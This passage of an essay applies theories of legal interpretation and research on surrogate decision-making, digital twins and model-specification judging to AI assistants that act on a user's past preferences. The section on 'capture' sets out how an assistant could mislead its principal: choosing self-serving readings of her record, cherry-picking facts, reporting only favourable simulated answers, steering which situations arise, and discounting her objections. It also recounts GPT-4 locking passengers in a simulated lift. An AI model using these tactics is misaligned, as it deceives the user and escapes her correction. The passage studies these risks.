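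Fixed meaning works well for new examples of an old kind, but "land and naval forces" does not literally cover an air force. Canale and Tuzet think that the clause's purpose can justify including one, even though its framers could have had no opinion about air forces. The Supreme Court refused to make a similar extension in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), when it held that a law about stolen motor vehicles did not apply to aircraft. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes would not extend the law "upon the speculation" that the legislature would have used broader words if it had thought of aeroplanes. He may well have accepted that the legislature would have done so, but this was a criminal law, and its words made ordinary people think of vehicles moving on land.

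Soames distinguishes two tasks that judges often confuse, one of which is finding out what the law already is. For Soames, the law is what the lawmakers actually laid down in adopting the text, not what they would have laid down if they had known all the relevant facts. He thinks Scalia reached the right result in *Smith* for this reason. The words "uses a firearm" leave open how someone uses it, and Congress took for granted that the law was about using it as a weapon. On this view, the Court had to work out what Congress had actually said, and it could do so without imagining what Congress would have said if it had known more.

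The other task is to change the law where it fails. Soames would allow this only when the law gives conflicting results, no result, or a patently absurd result that nobody foresaw. The judge should then identify the lawmakers' main reasons and make the smallest change that removes the defect while serving those reasons as well as possible. Other originalists draw a similar line between interpretation, which recovers a meaning, and construction, which adds to it. *Riggs* fits Soames's rule fairly well. Earl thought the statutes were meant to carry out people's final wishes, and they need only a small change to exclude an heir who killed to stop those wishes from changing.

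This separation shows when a judge has stopped reporting and started deciding, which talk of hypothetical intent tends to hide. It would help Ana's assistant be honest about the robot, but it wouldn't help the assistant choose. To serve Ana's main reason for her past ratings, the assistant would have to know whether that reason was the company or the house. Whittington's version of originalism calls for judicial restraint when the historical evidence leaves the text ambiguous, so that elected bodies can decide. Restraint is harder for the assistant because the old arrangement has broken down and Ana's mother needs somewhere to live.

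Originalists can also point out that many counterfactuals are clear. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, Earl of the New York Court of Appeals cited a law in Bologna that punished anyone who drew blood in the streets, and the case of a barber who had opened a vein there as a medical treatment. Even without a theory of possible worlds, it is clear that the lawmakers would have let the barber go. Much of the disagreement in *Riggs* was about the court's authority. Gray wrote that he would have liked to agree with the majority, and Landon hoped that the legislature would act. Neither argued that legislators would have wanted Elmer to inherit, but both denied that a court could enforce an answer the legislature had never given.

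But we can know what legislators would have decided in one unforeseen case without knowing what they would have decided in similar ones. New York's legislators would surely have disinherited a grandson who poisoned his grandfather for the money. It is less obvious what they would have done about a grandson who killed his grandfather by driving a cart carelessly, or about a murderer's innocent children.

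### Bishop Hoadly's remark

The worry that interpreters become lawmakers is much older than originalism. On 31 March 1717 Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, preached before King George I on the words "My Kingdom is not of this World". In the printed sermon, *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, he wrote that "whoever hath an absolute Authority to interpret any written, or spoken Laws" is truly the lawgiver, not the person who first wrote or spoke them. The *Constitutionalism* entry misquotes the phrase as "an ultimate authority".

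In the next paragraph of the sermon, Hoadly explains why the authority has to be absolute. He thought a society could safely let other people interpret its laws, because living legislators see what is happening and can step in to interpret the laws themselves. In his view, Christ had never stepped in this way since giving his law. Anyone with absolute authority to interpret that law would therefore rule in Christ's place, whether or not they agreed with him. Hoadly was arguing against churchmen who claimed such authority over people's consciences. He wanted Christians to go back to the original words, without an interpreter they had to obey.

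The encyclopedia entry disputes the remark using the example of Regina, an imaginary ruler who may not make laws about religion but decides for herself what that restriction covers. She orders all shops to close on Sundays and explains that the aim is a common day of rest. The entry argues that a rule can bind someone who has the final say on its meaning, because what the rule requires may differ from what that person believes or says it requires. In New Zealand, courts may not strike down laws that exceed constitutional limits, yet parliament generally respects those limits.

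That answer works when the rule settles the case and Regina gets it wrong. If the rule doesn't settle the case, it has no requirement for her to depart from, and Hoadly's description fits her. An assistant that decides what "never manipulate me" covers is in much the same position, since the instruction is meant to limit the assistant itself.

### One author, who may still be alive

A statute usually has many authors, who may have disagreed, and Brest's critique made combining their intentions a central problem for originalists. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made the point in the title of a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, and *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* (2024) is partly a reply to it. The problem remains even if every legislator would have given a definite answer. Suppose three legislators had considered Elmer's case and ranked the possible heirs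 as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | The daughters | The state | Elmer |
| Legislator 2 | The state | Elmer | The daughters |
| Legislator 3 | Elmer | The daughters | The state |

Two of the three prefer the daughters to the state, two prefer the state to Elmer, and two prefer Elmer to the daughters. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. What this legislature "would have decided" therefore depends on who sets the order of the votes.

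An assistant that acts for a family or a company faces this problem, but Ana's does not, because she is one person. Her views in different years may still conflict.

The usual reason for preferring public meaning to private intention is that citizens have to be able to read a law and know what it demands of them. That reason also has less force for one person's instructions, because nobody else has to live by what Alice tells her assistant. If she said "unhealthy" when she meant "fattening", the assistant should do what she meant. This makes it harder for the assistant to avoid questions about her intentions the way many originalists do.

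The largest difference is that Alice may still be alive to ask. She can explain what she meant by "unhealthy", while the drafters of the Eighth Amendment can't explain what they meant by "cruel". If she gave the instruction yesterday, the assistant should ask her, because she can correct its interpretation, as Hoadly's living legislators can correct their interpreters. After a year of daily conversations with the assistant, her answer is less reliable. She may misremember what she meant, or describe it in the light of what she wants now, which the assistant may have helped to change. Judges seldom have that kind of influence over the legislators who can overrule them.

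## How accurately earlier preferences predict choices in new cases

Nobody can check what New York's legislators would have said about Elmer, but researchers can test the same kind of inference on living people by having someone predict their answers to a new question and then asking them. If such predictions were nearly always right, the interpretive step might do little harm even if it were unavoidable. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors and relatives often have to apply the earlier wishes of patients who can no longer decide.

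### Relatives who decide for patients

An advance directive is a document stating what treatment a person would want if they lost the ability to decide. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that most people never write one, and that a directive often doesn't cover the situation that arises. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

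Doctors then usually rely on a surrogate, often a close relative, who is supposed to follow the substituted judgment standard. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should act on the answer. Tests of accuracy apply only to the counterfactual question.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that tested 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates on a total of 151 imaginary scenarios. In one, the patient has had a major stroke, is in a coma and can't breathe without a machine. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the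 patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

The same three researchers explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) that the studies used imaginary scenarios because nobody can find out what patients want while they are incapacitated. More than 90% of the scenarios were about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. The 68% therefore describes one narrow kind of decision and might be higher or lower for a question like where Ana's mother should live. The figure also depends partly on how the studies counted "I don't know" answers.

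Surrogates do better than the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, but much of what they know may be about people in general. *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* compares surrogates with a rule that always predicts the most common answer. Among 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, the surrogates were no more accurate than the rule. If 70% of patients would refuse a ventilator in some scenario, the rule predicts refusal for everyone and is right 70% of the time, without using any information about individual patients. It is wrong about the other 30%, who have the most to gain from having their own record consulted.

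Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether written directives help surrogates predict patients' wishes. They randomly assigned 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, with the surrogates they had chosen, to five groups. In the control group, surrogates predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine scenarios without seeing a directive. In the other four groups, surrogates first read a directive that the patient had filled in, which either dealt with specific scenarios or set out the patient's general values. In two of these groups, one for each type of directive, the patient and surrogate also discussed it. None of the four approaches significantly improved accuracy for any scenario or treatment. Discussion did make surrogates feel that they understood the patient better, at least in pairs where the patient had no directive before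 the trial.

A later trial at a Portuguese hospital, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, had a slightly more hopeful result. When a doctor led the discussion, agreement between patients and caregivers improved on eight of 12 questions, compared with three of 12 in the control group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 58 pairs the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which the only apparent effect of talking about end-of-life wishes was that surrogates were less likely to say they didn't know. A long record of its user could likewise make an assistant more confident without making it more accurate.

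Some of the surrogates' errors may not be their fault, because patients' preferences can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences stayed stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A surrogate who perfectly understands a directive written last year can still be wrong about what the patient would choose now. Someone who wants to defer to earlier preferences need not count that as a mistake, unless the change was only chance variation.

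### Patient preference predictors

If a simple rule predicts as well as relatives do, a better statistical model might predict more accurately. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their treatment preferences, values and circumstances. A "patient preference predictor" would then estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics objected that basing a patient's treatment on what others want doesn't respect the patient. Ana's assistant would face the same objection if it chose the care home because most daughters would choose it.

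Earp and colleagues designed a personalized version, the P4, to meet this objection. Developers would fine-tune (further train) a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records or questionnaire answers. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want and how they would want the decision made, for example how much to involve the family. It would also estimate how certain the patient was about these preferences.

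By April 2026, more than a dozen responses to the proposal had been published, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) tries to answer them. One critic, Sharadin, points out that features of a prompt that should be irrelevant, such as its politeness, can change a model's output considerably. Starke and Jox worry that the model could reproduce the views most common in its general training data, even if the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues regard both as technical problems that experiments will have to settle, and they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes the system they are developing as a "patient co-pilot" that learns people's priorities by taking them through scenarios.

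*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) is the closest thing to a test so far, though it didn't use a language model. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model learned from demographic facts, another from data that health records are likely to contain, and a third from richer information about each person's preferences. All three predicted people's choices more accurately than their partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. The models had a large advantage because they could learn from other people's answers to the same question, which nobody will have collected for a truly unforeseen case.

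Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 fails whatever the patient has written. If the patient's emails and posts contain their views on the decision, relatives and doctors should read those directly, along with the date and context, which fine-tuning removes. If they contain nothing relevant, the model still produces an answer in the patient's style, but the content comes from the general population. Readers can't tell from the answer which case applies. Marchegiani would use AI only to find and quote relevant statements.

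The dilemma is strongest at its extremes, but many records fall in between. They contain no statement about the decision, only dozens of small clues that a model might combine better than a grieving relative could. Marchegiani counts remarks about risk or religion as relevant evidence, but under this proposal relatives and doctors would still have to work out what a remark about risk implies for a feeding tube. In the trial by Ditto and colleagues, reading the patient's own directive didn't make surrogates more accurate. Still, if a relative misreads a quotation, another relative who has read it can at least challenge the mistake.

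### Digital twins

Researchers have tested language models much more thoroughly on ordinary survey questions. A "digital twin" is a language model that is given a real person's past answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public collection of answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions, and tested twins on answers they had held back. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark, which is how consistently people answer the same questions twice. People are therefore only about 82% consistent by this measure.

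Toubia also worked on a much harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited the same participants back for 19 new studies on topics that included hiring algorithms, privacy, politics and sharing misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 all of each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and then the same new questions the person had received.

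Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with that distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. The correlation across people shows whether twins tended to give higher answers when the people they represented did. The table compares the twins with three simpler methods and converts the accuracy into an average error on a scale from 1 to 7.

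| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average error on a 1-to-7 scale | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 2.2 points | 0.001 |
| None; the language model's own default | 0.734 | 1.6 points | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 points | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 1.5 points | 0.197 |

Digital twins, which are models given a person's full record, predicted answers to the new questions with an accuracy of 0.748. This is only slightly more than the 0.734 reached by a model given no information about the person, and random answers reached 0.629. The twins' accuracy also did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from that of a model given only 14 demographic facts. It was slightly higher than the 0.717 from the earlier test, so accuracy did not fall when the questions changed. The earlier test had not compared the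 twins with a model given only demographic facts.

The record helps more with the correlation, though 0.197 is still low. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that the twins of two randomly chosen people put them in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can rise while accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might say 3 for both, and twins with the full record might say 3 and 5. The average error is one point either way, but only the second pair of twins has the order right. That would help a researcher who wants to know which of two people feels less in control, but an assistant acting for one of them needs that person's own answer.

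The twins' answers were also too close to the model's default. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.175 from the answers of a model given no personal information, and by 0.252 from the real person's answers. They varied less than people's answers did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Starke and Jox feared this would happen with patients.

Peng and colleagues repeated the test with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its output turned off. They also trained a conventional statistical model for each new question, using the participants' earlier answers and up to 650 people's real answers to that question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that a large part of the problem lies in the record of earlier answers, which may contain little information about how these people would answer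 the new questions. A more capable language model could use the record better, but it couldn't recover information missing from it. Another method might still find more than this one did, and some of the remaining error is presumably unpredictable chance variation in people's answers.

Other prediction errors came from the model's greater knowledge. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to answer perfectly where the real people made mistakes. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans" and suspect that they may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies. A developer who wanted only to reproduce the earlier Ana, mistakes included, could therefore partly idealize her without meaning to.

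Tests published in 2026 used newer models and reached similar conclusions. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a panel that has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. Their design is close to deferring to earlier preferences, because they built each digital twin only from a person's answers before 2023 and tested it on that person's later answers. One task was to predict people's answers to regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics from their answers to one-off surveys. With no personal information, GPT 5.4 exactly matched 47.8% of the answers of 500 people. Adding background facts such as age and income raised this to 50.7%, and also adding the most relevant earlier answers raised it to 53.1%. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result of any model, at 53.6%.

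These percentages count only exact matches, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies in the table. For some misses, the twin may also have been right about the person before 2023, and the person then changed. But adding the personal history raised the match rate by only two or three percentage points over a few background facts alone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes the same pattern in personality questionnaires, where models often kept their average error low by giving answers close to what they would have guessed for anyone.

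The form of the record also matters. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarizing people's interviews hardly reduced accuracy in one earlier project, while a summary of the Twin-2K-500 answers gave less accurate predictions than the full transcript. Peng and colleagues, using the same collection, found that a short summary did about as well as the full transcript. So whoever condenses Ana's years of messages may also affect the prediction, and it is hard to know in advance how much.

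### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Predictions are better when the new question resembles ones the person has already answered. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), twins that had a person's earlier ratings of similar messages beat generic prompting by 12 points at predicting how effective that person would find a message. The person's record added far less in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues. Jia and colleagues' twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on subjective questions and unusual answers.

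A question can also be familiar to the model without resembling anything in the person's record. A famous experiment showed that many people keep whatever option they get by default. When Peng and colleagues gave the twins that experiment, they showed a strong default effect, but in a newly designed version they showed none. The model had probably been trained on descriptions of the original and reproduced the published result, which made the twins appear to understand people's behaviour. A developer who tests an assistant only on well-known dilemmas could be similarly misled.

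A model can score perfectly on a person's own record and still be wrong about an unforeseen case. Suppose Ana had rated 100 arrangements for her mother, all of them either at home with familiar people or among strangers in an institution. A developer fits a model to 80 of the ratings and tests it on the other 20. A model that has learned 10F, 10H or 5F + 5H will get all 20 right, but the three formulas give the care robot different ratings.

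The developer could test the model on people who have already chosen between a robot at home and a care home with friends. This would show whether the model usually predicts such choices well. It would be good evidence about Ana if she resembled those people, but the surrogates' results show how misleading such evidence can be about anyone in the minority.

The evidence is more encouraging for many everyday requests. If Ana has always rejected early appointments, an assistant can safely decline another one, and she will lose little if it is wrong. An assistant may answer thousands of questions like this for each difficult one like the robot case, so its overall accuracy could be 99% even if it got every difficult case wrong.

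### When there was no earlier answer

All these accuracy figures compare a prediction with an answer somebody gave. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues list reasons why this comparison is impossible for an actual incapacitated patient. There may be no record of what the patient thought, and nobody can ask the patient, who may die if doctors withhold treatment. A patient who recovers can say whether the decision was right, but the illness may have changed what the patient wants. The best available test uses competent people and imaginary scenarios, or patients who are about to lose capacity. Earp and colleagues argue that relatives' guesses are no easier to verify.

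That reply works when the patient had a preference that nobody can now discover. If the patient never formed one, a prediction has nothing to match, and testing the method on other people doesn't change this. If people with no view answer a researcher's question anyway, the score measures how well the model predicts replies to that question in that wording, not how well it matches a view they already held.

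Such cases aren't rare in medicine. In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, Wendler notes that the difficult scenarios are those that radically change the patient's mental state. Surrogates misjudge these more often, and people are unsure what they would want if, for instance, they had Alzheimer's disease. If a husband predicts that his wife would refuse treatment in that condition and she says she doesn't know what she would want, it isn't clear what a correct prediction would have been.

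Dividing a twin's accuracy by people's own consistency can make this problem harder to see. Suppose people asked a yes-or-no question twice give the same answer only 60% of the time. A coin toss is right half the time, so its adjusted score is 83%. The adjustment is reasonable if people have a stable preference behind their inconsistent answers, since no model could predict the noise. But people may also be inconsistent because they have no preference, and then the adjustment raises scores most on the questions where there is the least preference to predict.

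A predictor could instead report how often the person would say yes if asked in many different ways. Researchers can test such a report on living people. If the figure were near 50%, the assistant would know that the person may have had no settled view. The P4's planned estimate of how certain a patient is could serve the same purpose. With such an estimate, Ana's assistant would be less likely to present its own choice as hers, though it still wouldn't know whether to choose the robot.

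### Which way the errors go

Two predictors can be equally accurate but have very different effects. Suppose that of 100 patients, 50 want a treatment and 50 don't. One predictor makes 16 mistakes in each direction. The other makes 32 mistakes, all by predicting that patients want the treatment when they don't. Both are right 68% of the time, but following the second would give 32 people treatment they didn't want, rather than 16, and a hospital that earned money from the treatment would have little financial reason to object.

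When human surrogates make errors, they tend to err toward their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to decide much as they would themselves. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this tendency, because a surrogate who projects their own wishes will often be right about a partner who shares them.

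Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were biased towards technology. Compared with the people they represented, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and considered targeted online advertising less intrusive. If a twin of Ana had the same bias, it would accept the care robot too readily. To detect the bias, someone would have to compare the twins' answers with people's real answers and check whether the errors mostly favoured technology, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show the direction of the errors.

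## How an AI could capture a person through interpretation

A digital twin of Ana might accept care robots too readily, but it wouldn't gain from the mistake. Suppose instead that the company that makes her assistant also sells care robots, and that in training the assistant got a higher reward whenever a customer bought one. According to claim four, such an assistant could capture Ana when interpreting her preferences, by deciding what counts as her will while appearing to serve it.

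### Choosing the reading

An assistant that acts on Ana's record has little incentive to talk her into liking robots, because her later wishes don't affect how it scores the options. The indirect incentives Carroll and colleagues described may remain.

But the assistant can also favour the robot by adopting 10H, the reading on which all that matters is that her mother is at home. It can then recommend the robot and quote what she said about keeping her mother at home, without lying. If the company had sold places in care homes, the assistant could have adopted 10F with just as much support from the record.

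Capture occurs if the company's interest determines how the assistant reads the record. The recommendation alone doesn't prove this, because an honest assistant might also settle on 10H. One test is whether the assistant would have read the same record differently if the company had sold something else.

If $k$ cases have two readings each, and the choice in one case doesn't restrict the choice in another, the assistant can choose among $2^k$ combinations of readings. Ten cases give 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion. An assistant that tossed a coin each time would favour the company in about half the cases, while one that chose its readings deliberately could favour it in all of them.

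The record still limits the assistant. Suppose each of ten cases has four options and the record rules out two. That leaves 1,024 of about a million possible combinations, so the record has excluded 99.9% of them. But in each case the assistant still gets whichever of the two remaining options it prefers.

In practice the choices are often linked. An assistant that relies on 10H to recommend the robot can't rely on 10F next month without contradicting itself. So $k$ counts independent questions of interpretation, and one question may settle a hundred decisions. The number of combinations also doesn't measure the harm. Ten choices between two brands of soap have 1,024 possible combinations, but they matter much less than the single choice of where Ana's mother lives, which has only two outcomes.

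### Choosing the facts and descriptions

The assistant can also keep its interpretation of Ana's preferences unchanged and choose which facts the imagined Ana hears. If credible studies estimate the risk of a fall at between 1% and 6%, the robot's score ranges from 7 down to −8. By citing only the real study that found a 1% risk, the assistant can conclude that Ana would have accepted the robot. It can also stop adding facts when the answer suits it, for example after telling the imagined Ana that the robot is safe but before mentioning that its manufacturer is about to go bankrupt.

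The assistant can also ask several times and report only one answer. Suppose it tries ten descriptions of the robot on its model of the earlier Ana, and each has a 20% chance of getting a yes, independently of the others. The chance of at least one yes is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The assistant could then truthfully report that it got a yes, and leave out every no.

If a salesperson tried ten pitches on the real Ana, she would remember the earlier ones and might ask who had paid for the safety study. The imagined Ana has no memory of earlier pitches and asks only the questions that the assistant's model produces.

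### Steering which cases arise

An assistant can help cause the unforeseen cases it then has to decide. Ana's dilemma began when relatives and neighbours could no longer manage. If the assistant organized their visits, it might have looked for a replacement when a neighbour moved away, or it might have done nothing.

The gap in the record matters only once the old arrangement ends. Under 10H, both arrangements score 10, so the person loses nothing if the robot replaces the relatives and neighbours. An assistant that has already adopted 10H therefore has no reason to look hard for another neighbour.

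Ana would notice persuasion more easily than this. She would see the old arrangement fail, but she wouldn't suspect the assistant unless she knew about the replacement it never looked for. The assistant could also influence its evidence about her values by choosing what to ask her brother, unless it learned them through a process it couldn't influence.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives a reason why audits can miss such steering. Auditors often test a model on fixed prompts and candidate answers that someone else collected. In use, a model's own earlier answers shape what it has to decide later, and how it resolves one conflict can restrict its options at the next turn. Razeghi's argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but it applies directly to Ana. An auditor who only gave her assistant the choice between the robot and the care home would not learn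 whether the assistant had helped to create that choice.

### Biases that nobody intended

Training can bias an interpreter without anyone planning it. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini could recommend a party to each of 6,022 people from a German election survey, based on their policy preferences and priorities. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD much more often than an expert model did, and it hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke or its offshoot, the BSW.

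Gemini had each person's stated views, so the difference arose in the step from those views to a recommendation. The expert model might have biases of its own, and the comparison doesn't establish which was right. But a voter who received a single recommendation could not have noticed any bias, because finding the difference took thousands of recommendations and a benchmark.

Such a bias can amount to capture, because something other than the principal's values then determines what counts as the principal's will. When a company tries to persuade Ana, an investigator can look for its motive, but an accidental bias has none. A widely used model with such a bias may also push all its users in the same direction.

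### Who could object

If the assistant tries to persuade Ana, she can argue back, ask her brother what he thinks, or change her mind again a month later, but the earlier Ana can't object to anything the assistant attributes to her.

The present Ana can object to the assistant's interpretation of her earlier preferences. Suppose she says she never wanted her mother left alone with a machine. The assistant can reply that it follows her earlier preferences because someone may have influenced her present ones, and that her objection may be a result of that influence. Sometimes this reply would be right. If a chain of care homes had spent a year frightening her about robots, she might have wanted the assistant to discount her new fear. But here the assistant has an interest in the robot, and it is using a rule meant to protect Ana from its influence to discount her objection to its interpretation.

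Her objection could mean "I don't want a robot any more", which is a present preference that an assistant deferring to earlier preferences would set aside. It could also mean "That isn't what I meant", which is her testimony about the record she made. Influence can distort her memory as well as her preferences, but an assistant that dismisses both statements for the same reason discards some of the best evidence about what the record means. If nobody could overrule the assistant's interpretation, Hoadly would have called the assistant the true lawgiver.

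Persuasion has some advantages over interpretation for an AI seeking control. It might lead Ana to accept an institution full of strangers, which no reading of her record allows. She will also defend a decision she has been persuaded to accept, but may switch off an assistant that overrules her. An AI could combine the two methods by choosing a convenient reading of her record and then persuading her that this was what she had meant.

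### How models apply rules to cases the text doesn't settle

The closest experiments concern written rules for AI systems, which developers call constitutions or model specifications. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4 controls an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple later insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It released them after the researchers said that some time had passed, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. Asimov's laws include no rule for weighing the danger of a virus against the harm of being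 locked in a lift, so GPT-4 had to make that judgement itself.

Such judgements also affect training, because developers often ask people or models which of two responses better follows a set of principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this room for judgement "alignment discretion". They found an excessive amount of it in two widely used datasets, and the people labelling the responses often used it arbitrarily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what a developer has told a model by telling it to be "just", and suggests that the answer presumably depends in some complex way on the text the model learned from.

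To measure how much interpreters differ, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five models from other developers judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two of those rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, there was disagreement in more than 85%.

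These figures are less bad than they sound, because a single dissenter among the five models is enough to break unanimity. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, the panel would still disagree in about half the conversations.

The models' defaults matter more for capture. He and his colleagues looked at conversations where narrow and broad readings of a rule led to opposite verdicts. Without instructions about how to interpret the rules, all five models tended towards the broad reading, although on a few rules most of them favoured the narrow one. If Alice's assistant read her request to help her eat better broadly, it might cancel her dinners with friends. None of the models had anything to gain from broad readings, so this is at most an unintended bias.

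For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to meet the board wants a paragraph without caveats promising that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models. Where the written guidance was ambiguous, models from the same developer tended to have similar priorities. Claude models, for instance, favoured ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

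Zhang and colleagues then had three models check 5,000 responses from OpenAI's own models against OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged a problem in 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and OpenAI's model supplied one that contained no false statements. o3 rated the response compliant, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the requirement to be factual because it left out established theories. Accurate text is usually also reasonably complete, so whoever wrote "factual" may never have had to choose between accuracy and completeness, just as Ana never had to choose between the house and the company.

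The requests were meant to be difficult, so the judges would presumably agree more often about ordinary ones. No judge was consistently the strictest across kinds of case, and after checking, the researchers concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than carelessness.

### From past choices to principles to new verdicts

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Ana's situation because it starts from recorded choices. The data show which of two chatbot answers somebody preferred, but not why. A language model proposes principles that would explain the choices, and a second step applies those principles to new pairs. Different methods of finding principles produced lists that predicted people's choices equally well but differed considerably in content, much as 10F and 10H do.

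Even a fixed list of principles left room for interpretation. The researchers could give the list to a language model and ask for a verdict, or apply each principle separately and take the majority verdict. The table shows how often these two methods agreed, alongside how often models agreed in other tests.

| What stayed the same | What differed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The specification and the response (Zhang and colleagues) | Which of three models judged the response | 68 to 77% |
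| The principles and the pair of answers (Clifford and colleagues) | Whether a language model or a majority vote decided | 73% |
| One principle and the pair of answers (Clifford and colleagues) | Which model applied the principle | 72 to 73% |
| One principle, the pair of answers and the model (Clifford and colleagues) | Only the run | 80.5% |

With two possible verdicts, random choices would agree 50% of the time. In the last row, a model disagreed with itself almost 20% of the time when it applied the same principle again. Switching to a different model raised the disagreement only to about 27%, so most of it came from instability within a single model. This instability makes an interpreter unreliable, but it doesn't consistently favour anyone.

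The language model predicted people's choices on new pairs 64.5% of the time, against 60.7% for the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues don't attribute this advantage to the principles alone, because a language model can also fill in missing criteria and resolve conflicts according to its own background preferences. After the researchers improved the principles, the two methods were about equally accurate and agreed 78% of the time, which suggests that clearer principles leave the interpreter less to add. However, the data came from many people's preferences about chatbot answers rather than one person's record.

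A rule can also sound clear and still leave a lot open. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure a rule's ambiguity by asking a group of raters whether it permits each of several cases. If a share $x$ of the verdicts on a case is yes, the disagreement score is

$$4x(1-x),$$

which is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.36 if nine in ten say yes, and 1 if the verdicts split evenly. The rule's ambiguity is the average over all the cases. This measure distinguished rules that were designed to cause disagreement from rules designed to produce consensus, while a language model that simply rated each text for ambiguity could not. The researchers mostly used language models to simulate the raters, and compared the results with human disagreement in only one domain, university policies on speech.

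A score of 1 can mean that every rater is undecided, or that half are sure the answer is yes and half are sure it is no. If the raters are sure but divided, whoever appoints the interpreter can choose the verdict by picking an honest interpreter who already agrees with it. A company that wanted to sell Ana a robot could test several models and install one that already favors 10H.

### When one reading pays better

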